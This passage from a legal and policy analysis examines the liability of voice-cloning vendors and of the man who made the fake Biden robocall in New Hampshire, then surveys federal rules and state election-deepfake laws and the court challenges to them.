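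Even if he did know, one failure proves very little about deterrence. Suppose that 20 consultants had considered a scheme like this and the earlier penalties had deterred 19 of them. The public would have seen one set of calls, just as it would if only Kramer had considered it and the penalties had deterred nobody. People who drop such a plan rarely tell anyone. Comparing the number of schemes before and after the penalties would not settle the question either, because there are few known cases and voice cloning became cheap over the same period.

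The same uncertainty applies to dialling companies. Message Communications settled 19 months before Voice Broadcasting accepted Kramer's order. Other companies may have started turning away suspicious political recordings in the meantime, but Kramer would not have found out, because he took his recording to a company he had used since 2010.

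## The voice-cloning company and the man who made the recording

Neither Paul Carpenter, who made the fake Biden recording, nor ElevenLabs, whose software he used, appears to have faced a criminal charge, a government fine or a lawsuit over the New Hampshire calls. The only known penalty is that ElevenLabs closed Carpenter's account. Prosecutors would have struggled to prove that Carpenter knew what Kramer was planning, and in early 2024 hardly any American laws dealt with companies that supply voice-cloning tools.

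### What Carpenter knew

Carpenter says he thought that Kramer was working for the politicians whose voices he wanted and that their campaigns had approved the recordings, according to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). Kramer pitched the work as a way to save the candidate a trip to a recording studio, according to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024). "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," Carpenter told the Associated Press, in a story that Fortune carried (2024).

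Kramer supports part of this account. The FCC quotes him saying in a podcast interview that Carpenter "had no knowledge of how I was going to use it". The idea that Biden's campaign might tell supporters to skip the primary was also more plausible than it sounds, since Biden had stayed out of it.

Carpenter's lawyer, Brandon Kizy, went further, telling NBC News that Carpenter did not know the audio would have anything to do with an election or voters. The wording of the script makes that hard to accept, and Kramer wrote in his covering email, "We are launching around 6pm on Sunday". Carpenter therefore had good reason to expect that a message about voting would go out two days before the primary, though he may still have believed that Biden's campaign was sending it.

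His legal position depends largely on that belief. New Hampshire's voter-suppression law punishes people who knowingly try to deter voters by deception, and someone who thought Biden had approved the message would not have known that the voice was deceptive. Prosecutors could have argued that "save your vote" was misleading no matter who said it, but they would have had to prove that Carpenter realised this. The other laws fit him less well because he did not place the calls, choose the caller ID or decide whom to phone.

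Carpenter also says he deleted his emails with Kramer at Kramer's request. This did little harm to the investigation, because Kramer handed over the emails containing the script and the audio in response to a subpoena. Carpenter then told his story publicly, answered an FCC subpoena and gave the voters a written declaration for their lawsuit. Pursuing him would have risked that cooperation for little gain, since he had earned $150 and had no fixed address.

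### How ElevenLabs responded

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, was the first to publicly tie the recording to ElevenLabs. Its chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), published the finding on 25 January 2024 in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*. Pindrop's researchers removed the noise and silence, cut the audio into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. ElevenLabs then traced the recording to an account and suspended the account, according to an unnamed source quoted by Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*. ElevenLabs would not comment on the incident. It had about 40 employees at the time, five of whom worked on content moderation.

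ElevenLabs' rules already banned impersonating people without permission, but they allowed clones of politicians if listeners could clearly tell the clip was a parody. The company has since tightened its rules and controls.

| | January 2024 | Before the November 2024 election | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians' voices | Parody allowed | No mimicking of candidates or elected officials; software blocks hundreds of voices | Software screens uploaded samples for officials, candidates, celebrities and other well-known people |
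| Proof of identity | Credit card | Contact and payment details | A live voice check compares the user with the uploaded sample |
| Tracing | Company can match audio to an account | Signed metadata added to files | Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark being added to the audio |

In early 2024, ElevenLabs introduced its first blocks, which it calls "no-go voices", starting with candidates for president and prime minister in the United States and Britain. By autumn it had banned the use of its tools for all political campaigning and for voter suppression, according to its *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024). ElevenLabs describes its 2026 controls in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026).

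It is unclear how widely the live voice check applies. According to its *Safety* page, ElevenLabs requires technological verification for Professional Voice Cloning, but the page does not mention it for simpler clones. If simpler clones have no such check, the user's promise to have permission is the main protection for a stranger's voice.

### What closing an account achieves

A company's terms of service are a contract with its users, and the usual penalty for breaking them is losing the account. Carpenter showed an NBC reporter the message ElevenLabs had sent when it closed his account. He also used ElevenLabs to clone the reporter's voice, to demonstrate how he had made the fake, so he evidently still had access to the tool a month after the calls.

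Even a ban that works is a small penalty for the user. Making a custom clone with ElevenLabs cost $5 in 2025, and competitors offered the service free. In Becker's model, the fine (*F*) is a few dollars plus the trouble of signing up somewhere else. ElevenLabs used to promise to permanently ban users who broke its policies, but according to its current safety page, it reserves bans for "persistent or serious violators".

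Records make the threat stronger, because a vendor that knows who paid for a recording can give investigators a name, exposing the user to prosecution or a lawsuit as well as a closed account. ElevenLabs had traced the Biden audio to an account by 26 January, 12 days before Life Corporation gave the FCC Kramer's name. The account led to Carpenter, who could have identified Kramer, but Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether ElevenLabs had passed the payment details to New Hampshire. ElevenLabs' current *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) still leaves the company considerable discretion. It treats even a failed attempt to break the rules as a violation, but says only that the company "may" report users to the authorities, when the law requires it or to address a serious risk of harm offline.

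Payment records identify only the account holder, who may be a hired hand like Carpenter or someone whose card was stolen. Investigators also have to work out which vendor made the audio before they can ask for its records.

It was difficult to confirm that the New Hampshire robocall was made with ElevenLabs. The company offers a free tool for recognising its own audio. It says that almost everything the tool flags is ElevenLabs audio, and that the tool catches 80% of such audio if the file is unaltered. When Bloomberg's reporters tested a recording of the robocall, the tool gave a 2% likelihood of a match. The likelihood rose to 84% when they used a version cleaned up by Pindrop. A phone call removes some of the clues in the original file.

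A phone call also strips out signed metadata, because the line carries only sound. A watermark in the sound itself is more likely to survive, but ElevenLabs' announcement about SynthID gives no results for phone calls. General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for such tools. In Brennan Center tests between February and August 2026, most of them could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even material they had made themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

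### Tests of voice-cloning companies

In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make six popular voice-cloning tools produce election disinformation. Its researchers used the voices of eight politicians from the United States, Britain and the European Union, including Biden. With each tool, they tried to generate five false statements in each voice, on subjects such as election fraud, poor health and reasons not to vote, for 40 tests per tool and 240 in total. They recorded a safety failure whenever a tool produced a convincing clip in a recognisable voice.

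The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) found that the tools produced convincing clips in 193 tests, or 80% of the total. In 22 of the other 47 tests, the tool made a clip but the imitation was poor. Only ElevenLabs blocked any tests. It refused to clone the five American and British politicians, which accounted for the remaining 25, but it produced convincing clips in 14 of the 15 tests using EU politicians' voices.

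In 2025, Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, examined whether people could clone someone else's voice without their consent. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies had not taken basic steps to prevent this, asking users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had permission. The researchers easily defeated a fifth company's check, and the sixth company's was somewhat effective, according to NBC Miami.

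| Company | Convincing fakes of politicians, out of 40 (2024) | Blocked, out of 40 (2024) | How it checked consent (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | User's declaration |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | Not tested |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | Recorded consent statement |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | Not tested |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | User's declaration |
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | User's declaration |
| Lovo | Not tested | Not tested | User's declaration |
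| Resemble AI | Not tested | Not tested | Live recording |

ElevenLabs did best in the first test but no better than most in the second. Its list of blocked voices covered famous people, while Consumer Reports was looking at protection for everyone. The company responded by pointing to that list, its customer screening and its live voice check, according to Biometric Update. A list of a few hundred names would protect a president but probably not a county election official, whose voice could be just as useful for telling local voters that their polling place had moved.

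The companies also differed in what they knew about their users. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address to open an account. Although Descript had the best consent check of the six, it would have had little information to help an investigator find a user who had given a false name.

In the newest test, which covered only Speechify, law students at UCLA tried the company's free and paid services with a series of known scam scripts, and the software voiced all of them. The students also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to deliver the New Hampshire message, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). On 27 July 2026 the federation, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, and state attorneys general to investigate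 Speechify. The company's terms forbid deceptive clones made without the speaker's consent, but also state that it does not systematically review what users submit.

The complaint is an advocate's case against one company and gives no overall failure rate, so it cannot show whether the industry has improved since 2024. It does show that a widely used commercial service would still make the same recording two and a half years after the calls. Cloning was available on a plan advertised at $19 a month.

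### Negligence and product liability

A person harmed by a cloned voice could try suing the vendor for negligence. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and so caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Alternatively, they could bring a product-liability claim arguing that the tool's design was defective, usually by pointing to a safer design the company could have used.

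The facts offer some support for the second claim. ElevenLabs was blocking Biden's voice by May 2024, so a safer design was evidently feasible. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove earlier fault, but they may allow it as evidence that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that. A vendor whose own terms prohibited impersonation would also find it hard to call impersonation unforeseeable. The Consumer Federation of America makes that argument about Speechify.

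The lack of compensable harm is a bigger problem for a claim against the vendor. Most of the people Kramer called suffered a nuisance and an attempted deception, but no injury or financial loss. Negligence and product-liability law mainly compensate people for physical injury and property damage. The voters could sue the callers without such losses because the TCPA and New Hampshire's election laws set fixed sums for each violation, but those laws cover calls, not software. A vendor could also argue that Kramer's deliberate fraud, rather than its product, caused whatever harm occurred. Nobody appears to have tested these theories against a vendor over an election deepfake. A person who lost their savings to a cloned voice would have a stronger claim.

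### The FTC and supplying the means

Since April 2024 an FTC rule has prohibited impersonating government bodies and businesses, including their officials and employees. When the agency adopted the rule that February, it also proposed extending it to the impersonation of private individuals. The proposal would also impose gatekeeper liability on companies, including voice-cloning companies, that supply goods or services they know, or have reason to know, a customer will use for unlawful impersonation.

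The FTC does not appear to have finalized the extension. In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025) was still collecting signatures to get individuals covered. Under federal law, the July 2026 complaint against Speechify relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. This suggests that no rule on supplying the means was available.

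Even the full proposal might not have covered the New Hampshire calls, because the FTC regulates commerce and Kramer was not selling anything to voters. If his impersonation did not break the rule, ElevenLabs could not have broken it by supplying the means.

Section 5 avoids that problem because it applies to the vendor's own business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. When a stranger clones someone's voice, that person can do little to avoid the injury, because they have no dealings with the vendor and may never find out. The complaint also alleges that Speechify's safeguards are deceptive because they give the impression of protection that does not exist. That theory works only against companies that advertise safeguards.

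Under Section 5, the FTC also usually can't seek civil penalties for a first violation, as it can when a company knowingly breaks one of its rules. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* asked the agency to use its Section 5 powers against voice-cloning companies anyway. Neither the FTC nor any state attorney general appears to have announced a case against Speechify. In September 2026 a coalition asked Congress to hold companies accountable when their products facilitate fraud, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026).

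### Rights over a voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives people a property right in their own voice, including simulations of it. It also allows claims against anyone who makes available a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. The act took effect in July 2024, too late to apply to the New Hampshire calls.

The words "primary purpose" will protect many vendors. ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said in January 2024 that 99% of the uses the company saw were positive. Even if the true share were much lower, impersonation would not be the primary purpose of a general tool for narration and translation. A website that offered unauthorised celebrity voices would be easier to sue. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify has violated the Tennessee law, but no court appears to have held a general-purpose voice-cloning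 company liable under it.

Congress has considered a national version, the NO FAKES Act, which sponsors reintroduced in April 2025. It would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and would require online platforms to remove unauthorised replicas when notified. Its provisions on tools are also narrow and would cover products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

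Under either law, Biden would have had a clearer claim than the voters, because both laws protect the person whose voice is copied. Politicians may have little interest in a long lawsuit over a fake that the news media exposed within a day.

### Whether Section 230 covers a generator

Vendors may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Congress passed it in 1996, when the typical question was whether a website was responsible for a message a user had posted. The law bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. A service loses that protection for content it is responsible for creating or developing, even "in part".

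The user of a voice generator supplies a script and a sample of someone's speech, and the software produces new audio. The Consumer Federation of America argues that this makes the vendor a creator. It cites a 2008 appeals court ruling, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, against a flat-sharing website that required users to state discriminatory preferences. The court held that a service has no immunity for content if it contributes materially to what makes that content unlawful.

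The comparison to Roommates.com is weaker than the complaint suggests. Roommates.com required users to answer the unlawful questions, but ElevenLabs did not require anyone to imitate Biden or lie about the primary. Kramer wrote every word of the script, so a vendor could argue that its software turned his text into sound much as a word processor turns typing into print.

The best reply is that the voice was a large part of the deception. The same script in a generic computer voice would have fooled few people, and ElevenLabs' model made the recording sound like Biden. On that view, the company helped create what was deceptive about the recording, even though it did not know what Kramer intended. This seems the better reading of "in part", but no appeals court appears to have decided the question for a voice generator.

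A plaintiff might also avoid the question by challenging the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court considered a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. It held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the duty to design a reasonably safe product did not depend on what users posted. The court did not decide whether Snap was liable. A claim that a vendor should have checked for consent looks similar, while a claim that it should have refused a particular script is closer to treating it as a publisher.

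Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Federal courts disagree on whether the intellectual property exception includes state rights over a person's voice or likeness, so a claim under the ELVIS Act might survive in some parts of the country and fail in others. The Speechify complaint also points out that states may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but the next sentence of the statute bars liability under inconsistent state laws, so the outcome again depends on who created the audio.

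### Lawful uses, speech and downloadable models

Voice cloning has many lawful uses. People who have lost the ability to speak use it to get their voices back, and broadcasters can translate a speech while keeping the speaker's voice. Text-to-speech, a related technology, helps people who cannot easily read. ElevenLabs is supplying it to Brazil's electoral court so that citizens can ask for official voting information aloud. A vendor that had to pay for every misuse would probably raise prices or turn away some of these users.

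The volume of misuse could still be large. ElevenLabs reported in January 2024 that its users had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If Staniszewski's 99% applied evenly to all of it, the remaining 1% would be more than a year of audio. Human reviewers could not listen to all the audio, but software can screen it, and a vendor can check consent before a user creates a clone.

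Making vendors liable could also suppress lawful political speech, such as a comedian's imitation of a president or a candidate's message to voters in a language the candidate doesn't speak. Read literally, the ban on campaigning that ElevenLabs announced in 2024 would have stopped candidates from using clones of their own voices. A private company may set such a rule for its own service, but if a law made vendors liable for every deceptive political clip, most would have good reason to adopt the same ban, and a court might well see the law as an unconstitutional burden on speech. A narrower duty to confirm the speaker's consent would let candidates use the tool but would still prevent most parody.

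Downloadable voice-cloning models present a different difficulty because anyone can run them on their own computer, without an account, a payment or a company watching for misuse. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, published in October 2025 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, proposes a "voice consent gate" and provides example code as a starting point for developers. A person who controls the software can leave the gate out. The model's developer may be abroad, may have earned nothing from it, and may have no record of who downloaded it.

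This is Kraakman's problem of the customer who goes to a less scrupulous gatekeeper, except that here the customer may not need a gatekeeper at all. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told The Register that open-source software complicates matters but that she thought it was still worth pushing American companies to do better. Her argument has some force because convenience matters. Carpenter had experience with AI and could have looked for a free alternative, but he used a cheap commercial website. A refusal there would have delayed him and might have prompted him to ask Kramer whether Biden's campaign had approved the recording.

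## State laws on election deepfakes

By August 2026, 31 states had passed laws on election deepfakes. Those laws were in effect in 29 states, and courts had permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). When Kramer sent his calls in January 2024, only Texas, California, Washington, Minnesota and Michigan had passed such a law, based on the bills listed in Public Citizen's *Tracker*. No state appears to have convicted or fined anyone under these laws by the November 2026 elections.

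### Labels, bans and private lawsuits

At least 28 states require people to disclose AI-generated content in political ads, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). These laws allow deepfakes that carry the required label. Most time-limited laws apply for the 90 days before an election.

Minnesota and Texas instead prohibit political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland prohibits them all year. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon as having an outright ban. But a survey for the Wyoming Legislature (2024) and a memo for the Montana Legislature describe Oregon's law as a disclosure rule, so probably only three states have outright bans.

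In most states a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue the ad's sponsor to have it taken down, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). In Maryland only the state can enforce the ban. Montana and Virginia also give people rights over their likeness, which a candidate can enforce much like a trademark. These rights belong mainly to the person imitated, so they would have helped Biden more than the voters who answered the phone. California let any recipient of a deepfake sue, but a judge later counted that against the statute.

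### Which participants the laws reach

The laws differ in whom they make responsible. Arizona's applies to a "creator" who makes and distributes an unlabelled deepfake, according to a summary carried by Common Dreams (2025). Minnesota and New Mexico cover people who distribute one or agree to do so. Utah requires campaign committees, parties and others who spend campaign contributions to label deepfakes. California's AB 2355, which is still in force, requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

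State laws usually exempt broadcasters and platforms. Most states let broadcasters show deepfakes in genuine news reports, often with a disclaimer. A Vermont bill on platforms failed in May 2026.

Election laws have placed few duties on toolmakers. Colorado requires an ad's metadata to name the tool that made the deepfake, but that duty falls on the advertiser. California's AI Transparency Act, part of which took effect in August 2026, requires large AI providers to disclose that content is AI-generated, but it does not make them financially liable for a customer's election fraud.

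The table applies these approaches to people and companies in the same positions as those in New Hampshire.

| Position | Law most likely to apply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant who orders the calls | Minnesota's or New Mexico's | Utah's labelling duty might not cover someone spending his own money |
| Maker of the audio | Arizona's | The maker must also distribute the fake, and Carpenter only sent his to Kramer |
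| Dialling company | Minnesota's | It must have reason to know the voice is fake, and must intend to affect the election |
| Carrier | None clearly | Carriers do not normally hear the recording |
| Vendor | California's AI Transparency Act | Disclosure duties only |

A law must also cover sound to apply to a cloned voice. Minnesota's definition includes sound recordings, and California's AB 2839 covered "audio or visual media". The Texas law covers only videos, so it would not have applied to Kramer's recording, even though both of his dialling companies are in Texas. Pennsylvania legislators have proposed a bill on audio deepfakes alone. Few of these laws seem to have been written with phone calls in mind, but a ban on distributing deceptive audio should cover a robocall.

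### New Hampshire's two new laws

New Hampshire enacted HB 1432 in July 2024 and HB 1596 in August. The state could not use either against Kramer, because the Constitution forbids punishing someone under a criminal law passed after the conduct.

HB 1432 makes it a felony to knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame or extort them, or otherwise harm their finances or reputation. It covers audio, and it lets the person depicted sue.

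This wording would remove most of the arguments Kramer's lawyer made at trial. The law protects any identifiable person, so it would not matter whether Biden was a candidate. It does not require an election, so the straw-poll defence would be irrelevant. Prosecutors would not have to show that Kramer placed a call while posing as Biden, because distributing the recording is enough.

But HB 1432 creates a new difficulty, because a prosecutor would have to prove that Kramer meant to hurt Biden. Kramer's message was aimed at voters, and he says he wanted to warn the public about AI. A recording in which the president tells his own supporters to stay at home arguably embarrasses him, but a juror who believed Kramer's explanation could still acquit. Carpenter did create a deepfake, but he would have an even stronger defense on this point because he says he thought Biden's campaign had approved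 it.

HB 1596 requires a disclosure on deceptive deepfakes in political advertising during the 90 days before an election. Kramer's recording had no disclosure, which a lawyer could prove by playing it, without having to prove that Kramer wanted anyone to stay at home. But the law protects candidates, election officials and parties, so the defense could again dispute Biden's candidacy and the status of the primary.

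Arizona's law would have been harder to apply in a case like this one, because it applies before an election in which the candidate "will appear on the ballot", and Biden was a write-in. Legislators who copy that phrase leave write-in candidates unprotected.

### Texas

Texas became the first state to prohibit election deepfakes when it passed SB 751 in June 2019. According to a memo for the Montana Legislature, a person who publishes a deepfake video within 30 days of an election, intending to harm a candidate or influence the result, faces up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine.

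Texas legislators tried to expand the state's rules in 2025, but at least five bills failed. One of them, HB 366, passed the state House in April and died in June. Public Citizen lists no later Texas law on election deepfakes, and no court appears to have decided whether the 2019 ban is constitutional.

The short window mattered in September 2026, when Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint over AI-generated ads from the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. Counted back from election day, the 30 days did not begin until early October. Goodwin argued that they should be counted back from the start of early voting. Her reading makes practical sense, because a fake can mislead people who vote early, but courts usually read criminal laws narrowly, so it would probably need clear support in the statute. Patrick's campaign called the ad "obvious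 parody" and later removed it. Prosecutors do not appear to have announced any charge.

### Minnesota

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake, or to contract to do so, within 90 days before an election. The law applies only if the offender knows, or has reason to know, that it is a deepfake, acts without the consent of the person depicted, and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result.

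These terms fit Kramer better than New Hampshire's old impersonation law did. He contracted with Voice Broadcasting to send out a recording he knew was fake, two days before the vote, without Biden's consent. He could still have argued that he wanted to influence AI policy, not the result of the primary.

In 2024 the legislature extended the ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the period after absentee voting starts. A state or local candidate who breaks the law now also forfeits the nomination or office. Forfeiture can deter even a candidate with no money, but it does little to deter a hired consultant who isn't running for office.

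Questions about who may sue have slowed two challenges to Minnesota's election deepfake law. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked for an order suspending the law. Kohls had published an AI-generated video of Vice President Kamala Harris labelled as parody, and Franson had shared a copy without the label. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled against both in February 2026. It held that Kohls lacked standing because a reasonable person would not mistake his labelled video for real speech. Franson had standing, but she had voted for the law and waited 16 months to sue.

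The appeals court declined to say whether Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes violates free speech, so the state could keep enforcing it during the lawsuit, Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported.

X Corp., which runs the social network X, brought the other challenge. On 2 December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino held that it, too, lacked standing, because it had not shown that it knowingly or recklessly spread deepfakes, or that it meant to influence elections by doing so. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (Goldman, 2025) quotes her description of the company as "agnostic" about why its users post deepfakes. FindLaw reported that the wider dispute was not over. Neither challenge appears to have produced a final decision on free speech by early December 2026.

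X lost the ruling but learned that the law poses little risk to it, because a platform that pays little attention to its users' deepfakes will rarely have the knowledge and intent the law requires. The law therefore gives platforms a reason not to check for deepfakes, much like the dialling companies that avoid listening to their clients' recordings.

### California's two defeats

The Harris parody also led to California's best-known laws on the subject. Kohls posted it on 26 July 2024, and X's owner, Elon Musk, shared it the same day in a post that drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed AB 2655, aimed at platforms, and AB 2839, aimed mainly at people who distribute deepfakes. Kohls sued that day. X, the video platform Rumble, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the lawyer Kelly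 Chang Rickert later joined the litigation, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

California's AB 2655 required large platforms to block certain political deepfakes. The state agreed not to enforce it while *Kohls v. Bonta* was pending, according to the court docket published with Pollard (2025). In August 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230's protection for online services overrode the law. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. Mendez did not decide their free-speech claims, so rewriting the law to protect satire would not have changed the outcome.

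AB 2839 failed on free speech grounds instead. It prohibited people from knowingly and with malice distributing deceptive election content that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment that could undermine confidence in the result. The ban generally began 120 days before an election, and some parts lasted until 60 days after it.

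Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 but left in place a disclosure rule for audio-only content. On 29 August 2025 he ruled that rule unconstitutional too, because it applied to candidates portraying themselves and so singled out particular speakers. His final order protects only the plaintiffs, but others could cite his reasoning if California tried to enforce the law against them. No appeals court appears to have reversed either California judgment.

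### Why the First Amendment protects many deepfakes

American courts give their strongest protection to speech about candidates and public issues. AB 2839 restricted speech based on its subject and partly on its viewpoint, since it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not those that flattered one. Such a law must survive strict scrutiny, under which the state must have a compelling reason for the law and use the least restrictive means available.

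California met the first requirement. In *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Mendez, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, accepted that the state has a compelling interest in honest elections and noted that legislators had cited the New Hampshire robocalls. But he ruled against the state on the means it had chosen because, in his view, it had not shown that existing laws, fact-checking and public education would fail.

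California argued that the Constitution does not protect deliberate lies. The Supreme Court had rejected a broad version of that argument in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal. Governments can still punish false statements in established categories such as fraud and defamation, which usually involve a specific harm. But AB 2839 required only that a deepfake be "reasonably likely" to cause harm.

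*Alvarez* suggests that a state may also punish the lie of impersonating a government officer. Kramer's recording is closer to this than Kohls's parody is, because it used a sitting president's voice to give voters apparently official advice. But Biden was also a candidate, and much of the recording was ordinary campaign talk, so the exception might not have covered all of it.

AB 2839 also caused a problem for satire such as Kohls's video, in which the cloned Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Most viewers would recognise this as a joke, though California conceded that some might believe it. The law exempted satire only if it carried a label in lettering as large as the largest other text on screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and for some videos the label would have filled the whole frame.

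Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake in which a candidate calls for open borders might anger some voters and please others, so its effect on the candidate's prospects depends on who sees it. When Mendez asked at the hearing whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video that prompted it, the state's lawyer took no position, so people can hardly be expected to know how to obey the law.

Label laws don't ban election deepfakes outright, but they do compel speech. Mendez's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024) suggested that a narrow enough labelling rule could survive, and his later ruling applied strict scrutiny to AB 2839's disclaimers. In Greenwood's *Q&A* (2026), Adam Silver, who chairs California's campaign regulator, acknowledged that political consultants' research had found that AI disclaimers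 change how some voters interpret an ad. That finding gives campaigns an argument against label laws in other states, although a short label on a paid ad is a much smaller burden than one that covers a comedian's video.

### Lies about how to vote

Mendez suggested that California could write a narrower law against demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. The Supreme Court had similarly written in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that it did not doubt states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

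Such a law is easier to defend because these questions have official answers, so a court can look up the date of an election without judging anyone's political opinions. The harm is also more direct, because a person who turns up a day late loses their vote, and no later correction can restore it. The law would also restrict little satire. Michigan's Supreme Court took a similar approach when it narrowed the voter-intimidation law used against Wohl and Burkman.

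Answering false speech with more speech, as Mendez prefers, also works less well for robocalls, because a phone call reaches each voter privately, while thousands of people can see and correct a fake posted on X. His 2024 order quotes a 1927 opinion that recommends more speech "if there be time" to expose a falsehood. Kramer's calls left little time, though reporters exposed them by the next day.

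A law limited to false statements about how to vote would leave most deceptive deepfakes unregulated. It would not cover a fake recording of a candidate admitting to bribery, for example, even though the recording could change votes. It might also fail to cover the phrase "save your vote", because a defendant could argue that an implication is not a demonstrably false statement of fact.

Even a law on firm constitutional ground can fail to persuade a jury, as New Hampshire's voter-suppression law did in Kramer's case.

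### What enforcement has achieved

Montana is the clearest example of a state that enforced its deepfake law and was defeated. The 2025 law restricts deepfakes that misrepresent candidates. A political committee called Accountability in State Government sent flyers with photographs of candidates, altered with AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, opened investigations, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

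The committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026. Gallus said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters held that this did not end the case. On 16 September she found that the law probably failed strict scrutiny and barred the state from enforcing it against the two plaintiffs. The order allowed them to run the ads they had planned for the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). Montana can still enforce the law against others, but they would probably raise the same objection.

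Elsewhere, candidates have relied mostly on warning letters. In September 2026, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, told her Republican opponent, Derrick Van Orden, to stop posting AI-generated videos that attributed false statements to her. He replied with an AI-generated video of a duck. A North Carolina candidate sent a similar letter, although her state has no law on AI in campaign ads to back it up.

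| State | Action over a deepfake or deepfake law | Outcome by the November 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| California | Challenges to AB 2655 and AB 2839 | Permanent injunctions against the state |
| Hawaii | Challenge to the 2024 law | Law struck down |
| Minnesota | Two challenges to the ban | Law still in force; no final free-speech ruling |
| Montana | Complaints by three candidates | Investigations, then an injunction protecting the committee |
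| Texas | Criminal complaint by a candidate | No announced charge |
| Wisconsin | Private warning letter | No known penalty |

Courts have blocked state laws on election deepfakes more often than states are known to have penalised anyone under them. Penalties may be rare partly because an election can be over before investigators establish who made a fake. Prosecutors may also be reluctant to charge a candidate during a campaign, especially one who can plausibly claim parody.

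The laws may still have had some effect, since Patrick's campaign removed its ads. But a person looking at the public record would put the chance of a penalty (Becker's *p*) close to zero.

In July 2026 Hawaii passed a new law against using deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent. The consent requirement may bring the law closer to established rights over a person's likeness, but it could also create a new conflict with satire, since few politicians would agree to be mocked.

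### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could pre-empt many of these laws by passing a statute that overrides them. In 2025 Republicans tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a large budget bill. The Senate removed it in July, before President Trump signed the bill, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for State AI Regulation*. The administration's AI Action Plan, released the same month, proposed withholding AI-related federal funding from states with burdensome AI rules.

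On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that WashU Law's *All AI Regulations by Jurisdiction* lists among federal measures on AI. The order directs the Justice Department and the FTC to challenge state AI laws, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*. It does not repeal any of those laws, because a president cannot cancel a state statute by order. Federal lawyers would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the statute.

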